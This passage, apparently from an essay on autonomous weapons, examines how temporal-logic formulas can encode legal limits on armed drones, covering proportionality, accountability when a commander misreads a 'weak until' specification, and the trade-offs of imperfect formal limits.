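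They also change with time. A civilian lorry that carries troops to the front is a military objective only while it serves that purpose. If the staff put the lorry on a target list at noon and the soldiers get out at one, the proposition "the lorry is on the target list" is still true at two, and a formula that uses it permits the strike. The military character of tanks and warships is much more stable. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to such objects, which lawyers call military objectives "by nature". Earlier drafts by the CCW expert group included that restriction, but the July draft did not.

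Proportionality is even harder to turn into a proposition. The law prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. As a formula, this is G(r implies p), where p means "the expected harm is not excessive".

No one can fix the value of p when the mission starts, because both the harm and the advantage change. The ICRC discusses autonomous weapons that attack enemy radars as part of a larger operation against an air-defence system. The commander may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. If the commander calls off the larger operation after three strikes, destroying the fourth radar may bring much less advantage, so the same civilian harm could be excessive. p may then have changed from true to false, even though the fourth drone's sensors detect no change in the radar, the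 street or the people nearby. A fixed limit on civilian casualties wouldn't solve this, since it stays the same when the advantage falls. States also disagree about how much of an operation to count as one attack, so two competent lawyers might give p different values.

Formulas are much better suited to the other limits that humanitarian lawyers want. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the rest by target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. If z means "the aim point is inside the agreed zone", G(r implies z) states the limit on area. In STL, G[1800, 3600](not r) forbids any release from 30 minutes to an hour into the mission. A drone can usually measure position and time more reliably than hostility. Limits like these can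 make the possible strikes few enough for a person to assess, but the person still has to assess them.

### Who answers for a misread specification

Suppose everyone acts in good faith. A commander orders a drone to "hold fire until authorised". A specialist writes (not r) W a, the tool displays "no release until authorised", and the commander approves it, believing that withdrawing authorisation would stop the drone. Headquarters authorises an attack at 10:00 and withdraws authorisation at 10:05 because civilians have arrived. At 10:20 the drone fires and kills several of them. Assume the attack was unlawful.

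The ICRC's position paper does not cover the difficulties of holding users to account. But it states that the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks remain accountable for judging whether those attacks are lawful, and can't delegate that judgement to a machine.

The commander is the obvious person to hold responsible, and under Blycha and colleagues' scheme there would be a record of the approval. But criminal law usually requires evidence that the commander understood what they approved, and the record wouldn't provide it. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, most crimes require intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake of fact can rule these out. A commander who sincerely thought the drone would hold fire probably didn't intend to attack those civilians. The doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders answer for crimes they should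 have prevented their subordinates from committing, is hard to apply because a drone can't commit a crime.

Negligence is a more promising charge in military discipline, because a careful commander could have asked what the drone would do if headquarters changed its mind, even without knowing temporal logic. If most competent officers would have misread the specification too, it's harder to blame this one. Responsibility then shifts toward the institution if it knew how common the mistake was and still relied on an officer's approval to catch it.

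If the commander had said clearly that authorisation could lapse, the specialist made a technical mistake in translating the order with weak until, and is responsible much as an interpreter is for getting a sentence wrong. If the order was ambiguous, the specialist made a decision that wasn't the specialist's to make, and should have asked. If the specialist's superiors allowed 20 minutes for the job and provided no second reader, the specialist could fairly put some of the blame on them.

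The tool maker didn't choose the target or the moment, and its manual may have defined weak until precisely. But researchers had published evidence of confusion about "until" by 2022, so a company that later sold a weapons tool with an unexplained "until" on the approval screen could have foreseen that officers would misread it. One added line would have exposed the problem: "After the first authorisation, this rule no longer restricts fire." Whether victims could sue the company depends on national law.

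The state is responsible regardless of who misread the specification. Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, so a state could owe compensation even if courts acquit everyone involved. Because the state also bought the tool, set the training and decided how much checking to require, it seems to bear most of the moral responsibility in this case too, unless the commander or the specialist ignored a warning.

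State responsibility settles who should pay, but a staff officer also needs to know what to do before the next launch, so an armed force has to assign the checks in advance. For example, the specialist could certify the translation, while the commander answers for a list of outcomes that must never happen. Such procedures are scarce. An article about command responsibility and algorithmic targeting on The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers five draft procedures for units and notes that formal doctrine has yet to supply them.

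### A mistaken formula compared with a mistaken order

If the commander had given the same ambiguous written order to a lieutenant who then fired at 10:20, a second person would have judged the attack. The lieutenant would have had their own legal duties and would have shared the responsibility. With the drone, nobody judges the attack between the approval and the strike. The people who write and approve a formula therefore need to take more care than someone writing an order to a competent subordinate.

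A formula makes a release easier to investigate afterwards. Investigators can check the record of events from 10:00 to 10:20 against the formula to find out whether it permitted the release. If it did, the specification has at least one fault. If it didn't, they can look at the planner, the software that enforces its plans, or the weapon itself. With a written order, they have to ask two people what "until" meant to them, and both have reasons to remember it in their own favour.

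An error in a formula is also easier to correct across a force. Once investigators have found it, software can search the stored specifications for other missions that permit a release after authorisation has lapsed, and staff can withdraw them the same day. There is no comparable way to find the same misunderstanding among several hundred officers. This partly offsets the risk of one wrong formula spreading to many drones, but only after someone has noticed the first failure.

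### Whether imperfect limits are better than none

If a force rejects formulas because officers misread them, a drone that has lost its link may instead run on ordinary program code, which fewer officers can read, or on behaviour learned from data, which has no readable rule. An onboard language model could interpret a prose order during the flight, but no one could check beforehand how it would interpret "until" in every situation. Prose looks safer than a formula mainly when a person is there to interpret it.

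A flawed limit can still prevent harm. Even (not r) W a forbids every release before the first authorisation. Adding a rule with "and" can only remove traces from the permitted set, so a limit that is too loose never permits anything the other rules forbid.

But permitting fewer traces doesn't guarantee a better plan. Suppose a mission requires destroying either of two radars, and a new rule forbids releases near the northern one. The planner then attacks the southern one, even if it stands next to a block of flats, because no rule protects the flats.

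Commanders may also take more risks because they trust the limit, though no one appears to have studied how formal guarantees change their willingness to launch. As a hypothetical example, suppose a formal limit prevents 70% of the unauthorised attacks that would otherwise occur on unsupervised missions. If commanders respond by flying three times as many of these missions, the total number of unauthorised attacks falls by only 10%. If they fly four times as many, it rises by 20%. The case for an imperfect formula is therefore stronger when it adds to supervision the commander would have kept anyway than when it becomes the reason for removing the operator.

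The formula G(not k implies not r), where k means "the link is working", could avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding any release while the link is down. It's short and contains no "until", and if the drone wrongly registers the link as lost, the result is a missed attack. An officer who approved it would not have to foresee what an unsupervised drone might attack. But an enemy who jams the link could stop every drone from firing, which is one reason armed forces want drones that can attack without a link.
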